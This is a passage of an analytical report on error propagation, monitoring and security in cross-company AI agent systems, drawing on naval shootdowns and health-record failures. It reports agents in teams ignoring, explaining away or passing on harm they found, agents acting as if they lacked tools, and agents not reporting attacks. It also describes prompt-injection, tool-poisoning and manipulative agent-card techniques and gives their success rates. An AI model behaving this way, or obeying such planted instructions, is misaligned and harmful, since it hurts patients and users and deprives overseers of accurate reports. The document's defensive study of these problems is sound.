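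This evidence is limited because experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes they missed. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and mostly from programming, where users can test the result before relying on it. If the insurer has already acted on a message from a hospital's agent, it may be too late for the hospital to interrupt.

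A company can measure reviewers' attention more directly by adding known harmful examples to the stream of alerts and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 12 out of 20, the monitor and the reviewers together stop only about six of the ten harmful messages a day, despite the monitor's 99% detection rate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss examples could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that nobody review output they benefit from approving. But they warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

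Reid and colleagues would also set a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company would have to slow the system, pause its less important agents or add reviewers. This reduces some of the speed that makes agents attractive, but without a limit, reviewers get less time for each alert as new partners add messages, even though no one decided that they should.

### USS Gettysburg and the failure nobody reported

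Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters over the Red Sea. The fighters were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was there to protect. The first missile destroyed one fighter after its two crew members ejected; they both survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other fighter. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the fighters for more missiles.

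The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many conclusions redacted. It found that both systems that should have identified the fighters had been unreliable for weeks. The Link 16 data link was "noticeably degraded", and Air Force Times reports that it failed for about three hours earlier that night. Identification friend or foe (IFF) worked intermittently. According to passages quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the display sometimes showed old data, and the system sometimes failed to match IFF replies with tracks from other sensors.

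The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift changed while the fighters were on their way back, and the new operators didn't know that IFF wasn't working. They believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two fighters appeared on their screens as "unknown".

The investigation put more weight on training and command than on equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and the crew's failure to challenge decisions forcefully. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. After the first report that something was wrong, the officer overseeing the battle let almost five minutes pass without an order to hold fire. The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent",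 given all the information available. Breaking Defense (2025) adds that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

The equipment still needed repair. Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers. By December 2025, the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the ships' combat system, and had started 15 training initiatives.

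Better equipment alone might not have prevented the shootdown, since the crew also overlooked other evidence. But they could not allow for a fault they didn't know about. The screen showed an aircraft with no friendly reply as "unknown" whether or not IFF was working, although a missing reply is much weaker grounds for suspicion when it isn't.

A monitor of agent traffic can fail without anyone noticing. If a gateway stops recording messages, its list of alerts will be empty, as it would be if nothing had gone wrong. A monitoring channel therefore has to report its own failures to the people who rely on it as well as to the technicians who maintain it.

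A company can check that the gateway is working by sending it a harmless test message every minute that its policy must block. If the expected alert doesn't arrive, the system warns the reviewer on duty, and the warning stays on the screen through the next change of shift. Toyoda and colleagues ran a similar check before each of their experiments, starting only after the control had refused a forbidden action and the refusal had appeared in the records. A company could also compare the number of messages its agents sent with the number the gateway recorded, which would reveal a partial failure that the test messages missed.

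Pooled monitoring needs the same safeguard. If 50 of the 500 clinics stopped reporting, the total number of records requested would appear to fall, and an overseer might mistake that for an improvement. The display should show how many clinics are reporting and when each last reported.

The company also has to decide what its agents may do while the monitor is down. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the gateway refuses an action if it can't reach the store where it records the evidence. As with a missing credential, refusing works better for routine requests than for emergencies. The hospital could let urgent requests through, mark them as unmonitored and have someone check them as soon as the monitor is back up.

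## How shared formats spread and contain errors

Even a monitor that works properly lets some wrong messages through, because most automatic checks test whether a message is correctly formatted, not whether it is true. In the scan case, every message was correctly formatted, so the tool operator, the clinic and the insurer each passed on the records agent's mistake.

### Four ways for a message to fail

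| Failure | Example from the scan case | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The message is malformed | The records agent writes "last month" in a field that requires a date | The receiving software, at once |
| The two sides understand a valid message differently | The insurer means the whole course of treatment by "recent", and the records agent takes it to mean 30 days | Someone who compares the search with the insurer's rule |
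| A reference points to the wrong object | The records company returns the notes of member 8814 instead of 8841 | Someone who compares a second detail, such as the date of birth |
| The message silently goes nowhere | The insurer's request lands in a queue that nobody reads | The sender, if it expects an answer by a set time |

Malformed messages can be common. *MASLab* (2025), a software library for comparing agent teams, tested one method on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, and found that formatting errors caused more than half of the failures on two of three tests. That result was an outlier, and the model is now old. A malformed message at least produces a visible error. In the other three cases, every message can be valid, so a format check finds nothing. All four happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause any of them deliberately.

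### Why a valid format makes a wrong value believable

The "since" field in the search accepts only a date. An agent that is guessing must enter a value like "2026-11-01", just as an agent that knows the date would, and it can't add "I assumed 30 days". The doubt is therefore lost at the first hop, and the tool operator has no reason to question the precise value it receives. The refusal that reaches the hospital is based on that guess but appears as a decision with an identifier and a timestamp.

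Free text can sometimes preserve an agent's doubt, since the agent can write "probably", but it is harder for software to check. A structured field can hold both a value and its origin, for instance "start date: 1 November; source: assumed by the records agent", but only if the format has a place for the origin.

Agents seem to trust tidy input without checking it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a single case in which the later agents in a chain estimating a probability gave a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between an error's origin and its first symptom. In the Magentic-One runs, 90% of the logs contained evidence against the error, but no agent used it.

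### Tracks 4474 and 4131

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was sharing data with the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, over Link 11, a predecessor of Link 16. Each aircraft on such a link has a track number so that crews on different ships can refer to it. The airliner's track number changed during its seven-minute flight.

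The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history by the director of the Navy's history office, and a 1993 case study from the US Naval Institute add details about the numbers. Together they give this sequence, in local time:

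1. At 9:47 the airliner takes off. The Vincennes detects it 47 nautical miles away and reports it over the link as track 4474.
2. The Sides has given the same aircraft the number 4131. Within about four minutes of take-off, the Vincennes drops 4474 and adopts the frigate's number.
3. At about 9:50 an operator on the Vincennes reports that the aircraft has sent a military identification code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Another operator labels track 4131 "F-14" on the large screen.
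4. The number 4474 now belongs to a US Navy jet far away.
5. At 9:52 an operator selects track 4474 for five seconds. The ship's tapes place that aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots.
6. According to Cox, the captain asks about 4474 and hears that it is descending at 450 knots. This is true of the Navy jet, which is heading down towards its carrier. The airliner is climbing.
7. At 9:54 the Vincennes fires two missiles. They hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

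The captain's question about 4474 is the disputed part. Fogarty's report doesn't mention it and concludes that no "track crossover" took place on the link. But the investigators established only that 4131 never stood for two aircraft at once. Someone could still have used 4474 after that number had moved to another aircraft. The tapes can't settle the matter because the investigators couldn't extract any record of what the captain did at his console.

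After the shootdown, the Vincennes reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, which supports Cox. The airliner never flew much faster than 380 knots, while the aircraft on track 4474 was flying at 448. The same report gave an altitude of 7,800 feet. The investigators explained that figure differently, saying the airliner fell through that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

According to the US Naval Institute study, the old number probably didn't matter much. By the captain's account, 4474 reappeared on his screen when the airliner was about 20 nautical miles away, and he had already announced that he would shoot at that distance. But he waited until the aircraft was about half as far away, so a report of a descent could still have influenced the final order. The reviewing commanders also disagreed about whether it did. General George Crist thought the last report of a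 rapid descent "may have been pivotal", while Admiral William Crowe thought it unlikely that one piece of information had settled the question.

### The military code and the other causes

A second wrong reference is better documented. The operator who reported the military code had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His equipment showed identification replies from an area that stayed fixed unless he moved it by hand, so it kept receiving replies from near the airport after the airliner had left. The investigators concluded that he had probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground there and attributed it to the airliner. The ship's main computer, which matched codes to tracks automatically, held only the airliner's civilian code throughout.

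The operator saw the military code only once, but the "F-14" label stayed on the screen and looked no different from a label based on ten readings. The label also spread to people who had not seen the evidence. The commander in Bahrain heard that an F-14 was approaching and had no live data link to check this. The captain of the Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat, because it was climbing, slow and sending no radar signals. He later recalled assuming that the more advanced cruiser had better information, so he did not press the point.

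Many factors besides the track number and the code contributed. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, one of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn had thrown books and loose equipment around the control room. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. The airliner left 27 minutes late from an airport that Iran's air force also used, and it didn't answer repeated radio warnings. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence was inexperienced. Another officer called out that the aircraft might be a civilian airliner, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He had also taken his ship into Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats. Cox and the US Naval Institute study criticize him for this, but the public version of Fogarty's report left it out.

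Crowe argued that even without the "F-14" label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted the same way. If he was right, correcting the references would probably not have saved the airliner.

The small readouts at individual consoles had shown the same steady climb that the tapes later showed. The large screens in front of the captain couldn't show altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him. His air-defence adviser passed on the reports of a descent without checking his own readout. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. The sensors and the link had worked as designed, and the errors arose where people added their reports to the data.

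The equivalent for agents is any reference whose target can change while someone still relies on it. A2A gives each task its own identifier, which makes a swap like 4474 unlikely. But a link to "the latest notes" can later open a different file, and an agent's web address may lead to a new agent after an upgrade.

### Certified documents with errors inside

In health care, the largest problem has been valid documents with faulty contents. For *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 Certified EHRs Ready for Interoperability?* (2014), D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues collected 91 sample documents from 21 record systems, all in the format the US government had chosen for sending patient summaries between providers. They checked the documents with the validator used in certification and a second scoring tool, then inspected them by hand.

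Researchers recorded 615 errors and inconsistencies in medical documents. Some documents used the wrong code for a piece of clinical information. Others left out details that a doctor would need, such as how often a patient should take a drug. In some, the text for human readers disagreed with the coded data for computers, so a doctor and a program could draw different conclusions from the same document. The standard itself allowed some of the variation, because it let suppliers express the same fact in several ways.

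The samples came from suppliers and mostly described invented patients, so the study doesn't show how often real records were wrong or whether anyone was harmed. Suppliers had a strong incentive to send good examples, so real documents could well be worse.

D'Amore and other colleagues repeated the exercise in 2018 with documents from 52 technologies certified for a newer version of the standard. They found fewer errors after four years of shared, government-funded work on the format, but important problems with the data remained. They again recommended testing the quality of the contents as well as the format.

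### The queue that nobody watched

In October 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs launched a new record system at its hospital in Spokane, Washington. Doctors used it to order blood tests, scans and specialist appointments. If the system couldn't match an order to a valid destination, it put the order in what staff later called the "unknown queue" without alerting the doctor.

*The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022), a report by the department's inspector general, found that the system failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders between October 2020 and June 2021. Clinical reviewers assessed 1,286 events and found that 149 had harmed patients. In one of the most serious, a psychiatrist ordered a follow-up appointment for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, but the order went to the unknown queue and nobody scheduled the appointment.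 The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and a plan to die, and was admitted to hospital.

The supplier, Cerner, had built the queue to catch orders that would otherwise have disappeared. But it hadn't told the hospital's staff that the queue existed, so no one was responsible for emptying it. A doctor who looked at the record saw an order that appeared to have gone through.

An A2A task could fail in much the same way. The hospital can tell from the "submitted" state that the insurer's system has accepted its request, but not whether any agent or person is working on it. If the insurer retires the agent that handles these requests, the task could stay "submitted" for weeks. Both companies' logs would look normal, because neither would record that the work had not been done.

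### Errors in teams of agents

Experiments with agents began by cataloguing failures. The best-known catalogue is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) of 2025, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises as 1,642 logs from seven software frameworks, sorted into 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents and weak checking of the result.

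*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems behind MAST each had one coordinator and a shared workspace. Agents that belong to different companies have neither. Some of the older failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, can't occur between them because each agent keeps its own history. New failures appear because an action can faithfully serve one agent's principal and fail another's. For example, the insurer might be content with a search that finds too few notes.

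*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how a team's structure affects errors. It tested 260 combinations of model, task set and structure, giving single agents and teams the same tools and computing budget.

| Structure | How the agents work | Error amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Alone | 1.0 |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns the work and checks it | 4.4 |
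| Hybrid | A coordinator, with some direct contact between agents | 5.1 |
| Decentralised | The agents debate with one another | 7.8 |
| Independent | Separately, with no checks before the results are combined | 17.2 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They failed at 63% of tasks, compared with about 53% for single agents, a ratio of roughly 1.2. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures of coordination, error amplification was no longer a statistically significant predictor of performance.

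*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes Kim and colleagues' figure of 17.2 as a measured "error-amplification factor" without their definition of the term. It defines error amplification as a team's chance of failure divided by a single agent's, and proves that for independent agents this ratio can't exceed the number of agents. Kim and colleagues' teams had no more than four agents, so the two papers use the same term for different quantities, just as two companies can mean different things by "recent".

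The table's ranking is more useful than its numbers, and other work supports it. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted faulty agents in teams. Teams with a hierarchy withstood the faulty agents better than teams that discussed everything as equals. But a coordinator isn't always worth having. In Kim and colleagues' tests, centralised teams did 81% better than single agents at financial analysis but 50% worse at a planning task whose steps had to be done in order. A request that passes from company to company is also a sequence of steps, and usually has no coordinator.

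### Why agents in teams check less

A team of agents can do less checking than a single agent, even though it has more potential checkers. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers deliberately chose data on which no program could do both, so the agents had to decide what to sacrifice. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents that ran on the same model.

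With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. But the gap didn't consistently grow with capability across tasks. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

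In the sepsis task, teams scored lower than single agents mainly because of diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and so to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover it, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, and the behaviour was labelled by a language model that knew how each run had ended, although it had to support every label with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviour explained much less of the difference.

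Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review one another's work didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best results came from combining a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, with one agent who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it.

That second measure is hard to copy across companies. The hospital can put an agent in charge of its own part of the scan request, but that agent can't test or change the records company's search. The experiments also covered only Claude models in teams with a shared workspace, so they may understate the problem for agents that see only each other's messages. The US Navy had the same difficulty with equipment. Rogers and Zemore, in *Integration and Interoperability Fratricide Safety*, explain that analysing the safety of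 each system on a ship did not reveal the risks of running them all together, so engineers also had to analyse the combination.

### Five hops at 5%

Suppose a request passes through five hops, and each has a 5% chance of introducing an error. About 23% of chains (1 − 0.95⁵) will contain at least one error. If the receiver at each boundary catches and corrects 80% of the errors from the hop before, only 1% of hops pass on an error, and the share of chains with an uncorrected error falls to about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵).

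This assumes that errors at different hops are independent and that every error is equally easy to catch. Neither is likely to be quite true. If all five companies use the same model, they may all read "recent" as 30 days, and a checker built on that model would see nothing odd. The assumption matters most for anyone who hopes to improve the result by adding checks:

| Checks at each boundary | Chains with an error |
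|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| One check that catches 80% | 5% |
| Two checks that catch 80% each, independently | 1% |
| Two checks that both miss the same 20% | 5% |
| One check that catches 80% and can also catch errors from earlier hops | 1.2% |

A second check that misses the same errors as the first adds work but no protection. A check that also covers earlier hops does almost as well as two independent checks, because an error from the first hop has to get past five checks instead of one. But the last company can check earlier hops only if it receives the original request along with the work. Without it, the clinic had no way of knowing that the insurer needed six weeks of notes.

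Checks also stop good messages. If each check wrongly held up 2% of correct requests, almost 10% of five-hop chains would be delayed. Companies also can't take the 80% figure for granted, because reviewers achieved so little in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams.

### Validation, provenance, acknowledgement and restated intent

Validation is the easiest safeguard to apply, and software can run it on every message. It stops malformed messages, and with added rules it can stop some implausible ones, such as a treatment search that covers only 30 days. It can't catch a wrong value that is plausible. The health documents also show that relying on validation is risky, because people may mistake a validator's approval of the format for approval of the contents.

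Provenance helps when a value looks more certain than it is. The captain of the Vincennes would have learned more from "F-14, from one reading at 9:50, not repeated" than from "F-14". But someone has to read the provenance and have time to act on it. The unused evidence in Wang and colleagues' logs suggests that agents often won't use it, and the captain had only minutes to act.

An acknowledgement protects against lost messages only if it comes from whoever will do the work. An automatic reply from the receiving server would not have helped the patients in Spokane, because the system had accepted their orders. The sender also needs a deadline after which it raises an alarm, since a clinic that never received an order can't report it missing. Acknowledgements don't detect errors in the content of a request. They also add traffic, and a sender that repeats an unanswered request may end up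 with two appointments unless both copies carry the same identifier.

Restated intent is the only one of the four aimed directly at misunderstandings. Before it acts, the receiving agent tells the requesting agent exactly what it is about to do, as pilots do when they read an instruction back to air traffic control. The records agent would have replied, "I will search for physiotherapy notes for member 8841 from 1 November to 1 December." The insurer's agent could have compared those dates with its six-week rule and corrected them. Repeating a wrong member number would not reveal the error, so the restatement should also include a detail that wasn't in the request, such as the patient's date of birth.

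Restatement also takes the most time and work of the four. It adds a message and a wait at every hop, and the sender has to compare the restatement with its goal instead of approving it automatically. Two agents built on the same model could still agree on the same misreading. The insurer would also have to disclose more about why it wants the notes so that a later company could check against the original goal, and the patient might prefer to keep that reason private. A company could reasonably save restatement for requests where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and rely on validation and acknowledgement for the rest.

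## Attack surface and concentration of risk

An attacker can deliberately cause the failures that happened by accident in the scan case. Someone who wanted the patient's notes could publish a card for a fake records company, hide instructions in a document the insurer's agent reads, or take over a tool the agent already uses. A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider can reach or influence it.

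### Reach, shared flaws and central services

A common protocol lets more strangers contact an agent. It also puts the same software into many products, so one flaw can expose all of them, and it leads companies to depend on a few central services, such as gateways and login providers. These effects need different remedies. For example, a hospital can block strangers by accepting requests only from known partners, but it is still exposed to a flaw in a library that all its partners use or an outage at their shared login provider.

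Sharing code can reduce the average number of flawed integrations while making it more likely that all of them fail at once. Suppose 20 companies have 190 private integrations, each with an independent 5% chance a year of an exploitable flaw. On average, 9.5 integrations are exposed each year, and there is practically no chance that all 190 are exposed at once. If the companies replace them with one well-tested library that has a 2% chance a year of a flaw, the average falls to 3.8, but all 190 are exposed together about once in 50 years.

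The 2% is an assumption, but there are reasons to expect shared code to improve. Anyone can inspect a published protocol, several companies can share the cost of a defence, and one fix can reach every user.

Two flaws in MCP software illustrate this. In April 2025, the security firm Oligo reported a critical flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, that let a malicious website run commands on a developer's computer. The maintainers released a fix on 13 June. Another firm, JFrog, found a critical flaw in mcp-remote, which connects agents to remote servers. Its maintainer released a fix on 17 June, and JFrog published the details on 9 July. By then, mcp-remote had been downloaded more than 437,000 times. Both fixes were available to everyone as soon as they were released, but they protected only the people who installed them.

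*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) cites 99 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities related to MCP in 2025. That number can't show that MCP is less safe than private code, because outsiders can rarely inspect private integrations, and flaws in them seldom reach a public catalogue.

### False claims in agent cards

A false agent card can imitate another company's, exaggerate what the agent does or contain instructions aimed at the model that reads it.

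*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two reviewers judged 282 of them harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent that "should be the top recommendation". The reviewers judged only the text, so some of the harmless-looking cards may still belong to dishonest agents. Nobody could run a similar census of private integrations because they have no standard public address.

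Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tested a defence in which a separate model, with no access to tools, checks each card before the agent relies on it. They took 60 harmless cards and made ten altered versions of each. The best checker, GPT-5.5, caught 97% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. It did less well on the 310 real cards, where it caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones but wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false. On a set of invented cards, nine models caught between 26% and 92%, so a company can't assume that every model will be an effective checker.

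Near-copies of a genuine card are much harder to detect. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave models one genuine card and ten altered copies, and the models failed to identify the genuine card in about 82% of trials. Picking at random would have failed in 91%, so reading the text helped only a little.

A hospital that knows the insurer's signing key could use a digital signature to detect an impostor, though the signature would not reveal whether the company itself was dishonest. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) criticised A2A for not making signatures mandatory, and version 1.0 still leaves them optional.

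### Prompt injection passed between agents

An agent that reads a malicious web page may pass the page's instructions on to other agents, which may trust them more because they come from a fellow agent. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) tested whether dividing work between agents adds risk. They gave single agents and teams the same model, task, tools and browser, and the attacker controlled only web pages. The table shows how often two of the attacks succeeded, based on 36 runs per figure.

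| Model | Password theft: one agent | Password theft: team | Session-data theft: one agent | Session-data theft: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

Teams were often easier to attack. Some of GPT-5.2's apparent resistance came from agents that acted as if they lacked the tools to finish the job when they had them. A third attack trapped agents in a loop of handing work back and forth, so it could affect only teams. Without added defences, it succeeded in an average of 80% of runs against three of the models and never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

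Malla and Siby then added safety instructions to the agents' prompts. In the session-data test, this reduced the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 teams to zero but barely helped GPT-5.2 teams. The agents belonged to a single team and didn't use A2A, so the experiment measured the effect of dividing up work, not of the protocol.

The agents also often failed to report attacks they resisted. GPT-5.4 withheld the password in 57% of all its runs but warned the user in only about 1%. An overseer would see an unfinished task and have no reason to warn other companies about the website.

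Another defence is to sign every message between agents and attach a record of its origin. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested this on a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. Signing reduced the success rate of injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%. Paul and Nandy argue that injected instructions can't forge a signature, but a hijacked agent can sign the harmful message with its own valid key. Between companies, signatures would probably be better at tracing such a message than at stopping it. The experiment also used models from 2024 and a fixed set of attacks, and Paul and Nandy warn that attackers who adapt could do better.

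An outside agent may not need hidden instructions to cause harm. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested personal assistants with outside agents that sold travel, property and insurance. These agents made requests that sounded relevant, such as asking about retirement plans to help find a suitable home. Depending on the model, they obtained private information in 37% to 88% of attempts and caused unauthorised actions in 2% to 60%. The study used models from 2025 and did not test any defences. In the same way, an insurer's agent could ask for a patient's whole medical history "to speed up approval", and a filter that looks for suspicious commands would miss the request.

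Defences have received less attention than attacks. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on multi-agent security, found 44 works devoted mainly to evaluation. Of these, 42 tested an attack or failure, but only 16 also tested a defence. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,356 test cases on six agent systems with older models and found that defences developed in simplified settings often failed in more realistic ones. Some narrow defences created new weaknesses.

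### Malicious and altered tools

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the agent in the description of an MCP tool. *MCPTox* (2025) tested this on real MCP servers, because earlier benchmarks mostly used simulated ones. According to the summary in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), the test covered 1,348 malicious cases on 45 servers, most of the 20 agent setups did badly, and more capable models were often easier to exploit.

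Some newer models are much less vulnerable to tool poisoning. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 was vulnerable in 8 of 530 cases (1.5%), compared with 245 of 493 (49.7%) for Amazon Nova Pro. None of the software frameworks around the models added a deliberate defence. A company that switched to a cheaper model could therefore become far more vulnerable without changing anything else. Its partners might not notice, because its agent card doesn't have to name the model.

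A tool can also become malicious after a company has approved it. Lotfi and Karim describe postmark-mcp, a tool for sending email that worked properly for fifteen releases. The next release added one line of code that secretly sent a copy of every outgoing email to an attacker. Koi Security, the firm that discovered it, estimated from downloads that it had reached hundreds of organisations. A company that checked the tool only at installation would have missed the change. Companies can guard against this by locking the tool to the approved version and reviewing every update, but *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) found that the scanners then available didn't detect malicious servers reliably.

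Tools built without malicious intent can also have exploitable flaws. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) tested tools that passed untrusted input to a dangerous operation without checking it. Its defence added a warning about the specific flaw to the tool's description and made the agent reconsider each call before making it.

| Warning in the tool's description | Attack success without reconsidering | Attack success after reconsidering |
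|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| About the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| About the right flaw | 6.69% | 0.04% |

Reconsidering the call helped most. Even a warning about the wrong flaw helped considerably, which suggests the warnings worked partly by making the agent more cautious generally. A company that adopts this defence should also measure how many legitimate calls its agents refuse.

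### Excessive permissions

If the records agent can read every patient's notes, an attacker who hijacks it can too. Paul and Nandy limited each of their six agents to the tools its role required. A gateway enforced these limits regardless of what an agent said, and it blocked every attempt they observed to use a tool outside an agent's role.

The limits were less effective at preventing deception. Instructions hidden in tool results still succeeded in 34% of attempts, down from 43%. An agent allowed to fetch physiotherapy notes can still fetch another patient's notes, or send the correct ones to the wrong company. Paul and Nandy report that combining all four of their defences reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, though their results by category average about 3.2%.

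Permissions that are safe individually can also be harmful in combination. Lotfi and Karim give the example of a clinical agent that speeds up several discharges. Each decision is justified, but together they break a rule about how long patients must stay under observation. A gateway that checks one action at a time would allow all of them.

### FHIR applications in 2021

Health care, for example, has a sound data-sharing standard, FHIR, but weak software around it. In 2021, the security researcher Alissa Knight tested three live FHIR services that supplied data to 48 apps and other programs. The main kinds of software included patients' apps and the systems of aggregators, companies that collect records from many providers and pass them on to apps.

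Knight could reach more than four million patient and clinician records with one patient's login. The services checked that she had logged in, but not that the records she requested belonged to that patient. About half of the apps also contained keys or tokens that an attacker could extract.

Knight found the weaknesses mainly in the apps and aggregators, not in FHIR itself or the hospitals' main record systems. FHIR leaves much of access control to whoever implements it, so a company could send valid FHIR messages to the wrong person. Approov, which sells security for mobile apps, sponsored the tests, and Knight didn't choose a random sample. Her results show that the weaknesses were real and serious, but not how common they were.

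In the scan case, the records company acts as an aggregator. The clinic could secure its own FHIR server perfectly and still lose control of the notes once the records company had a copy.

### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, owned by UnitedHealth Group, passes claims, payments and requests for approval between US health-care providers and insurers. Before a cyberattack in 2024, it handled about 15 billion transactions a year. On 12 February that year, criminals used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, a second check beyond the password. Nine days later they encrypted the company's systems, and the company disconnected them to contain the attack.

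Hospitals and pharmacies across the country could no longer process many claims and prescriptions normally. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, including delays in authorising treatment. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, which did not undo the data theft. The final number of people affected, reported in 2025, was about 192.7 million, more than half the US population.

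The attackers exploited a poorly protected login, not a flaw in the format of medical claims. The damage was large because many organisations depended on one intermediary. Even with shared formats, many hospitals found it difficult to switch to a competitor because they still had to set up new connections and arrangements with insurers.

A standard doesn't require companies to use one intermediary. Change Healthcare's size also came from mergers and from the convenience of connecting once instead of separately to every insurer. Companies may choose a central agent gateway for the same convenience, and because a gateway that can read everyone's messages is useful for oversight. Such a gateway is also an attractive target. Thieves could obtain its stored logs and credentials, and an outage could cut off companies' connections and monitoring at the same time. Storing less data at the gateway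 would limit a theft, but companies would still need a tested alternative route to keep working during an outage.

### The unencrypted drone video

In December 2009, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that militants in Iraq had used $26 software to intercept some live video from US Predator drones. American forces had found recordings on a captured laptop in 2008 and on other laptops in 2009. Officials had no evidence that the militants had taken control of a drone.

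Officials had known about the weakness since the Bosnian campaign of the 1990s. According to the newspaper's sources, officials had assumed that local opponents wouldn't know how to exploit it, and fixing it would have added cost and delay. Compatibility also mattered. The drone's manufacturer used some proprietary communications technology that didn't work readily with common encryption systems, and some officials feared that encryption would make it harder to share video quickly within the US military and with allies.

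These explanations came largely from unnamed officials, so we can't tell how much each reason mattered. But they suggest that both private technology and the wish to share can weaken security. A common standard with built-in encryption might have solved both problems if every receiver had supported it.

Adding encryption to drones later was slow. In October 2012, *Wired* reported that only 30% to 50% of Predator and Reaper drones had fully encrypted transmissions. A drone can't switch to encrypted video without cutting off troops whose receivers can't decode it. Requiring signatures on agent cards could cause a similar problem, because agents would have to reject every older unsigned card.

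### Protocol text, implementations and connection itself

| Source of the risk | Examples | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol text | A2A permits unsigned cards and doesn't verify claimed skills | A change to the standard |
| Implementation | The MCP Inspector flaw; FHIR services that returned other patients' records | Testing, fixes and prompt updates |
| Connection itself | An outside agent persuades another to reveal private information | Fewer partners, less access and independent checks |

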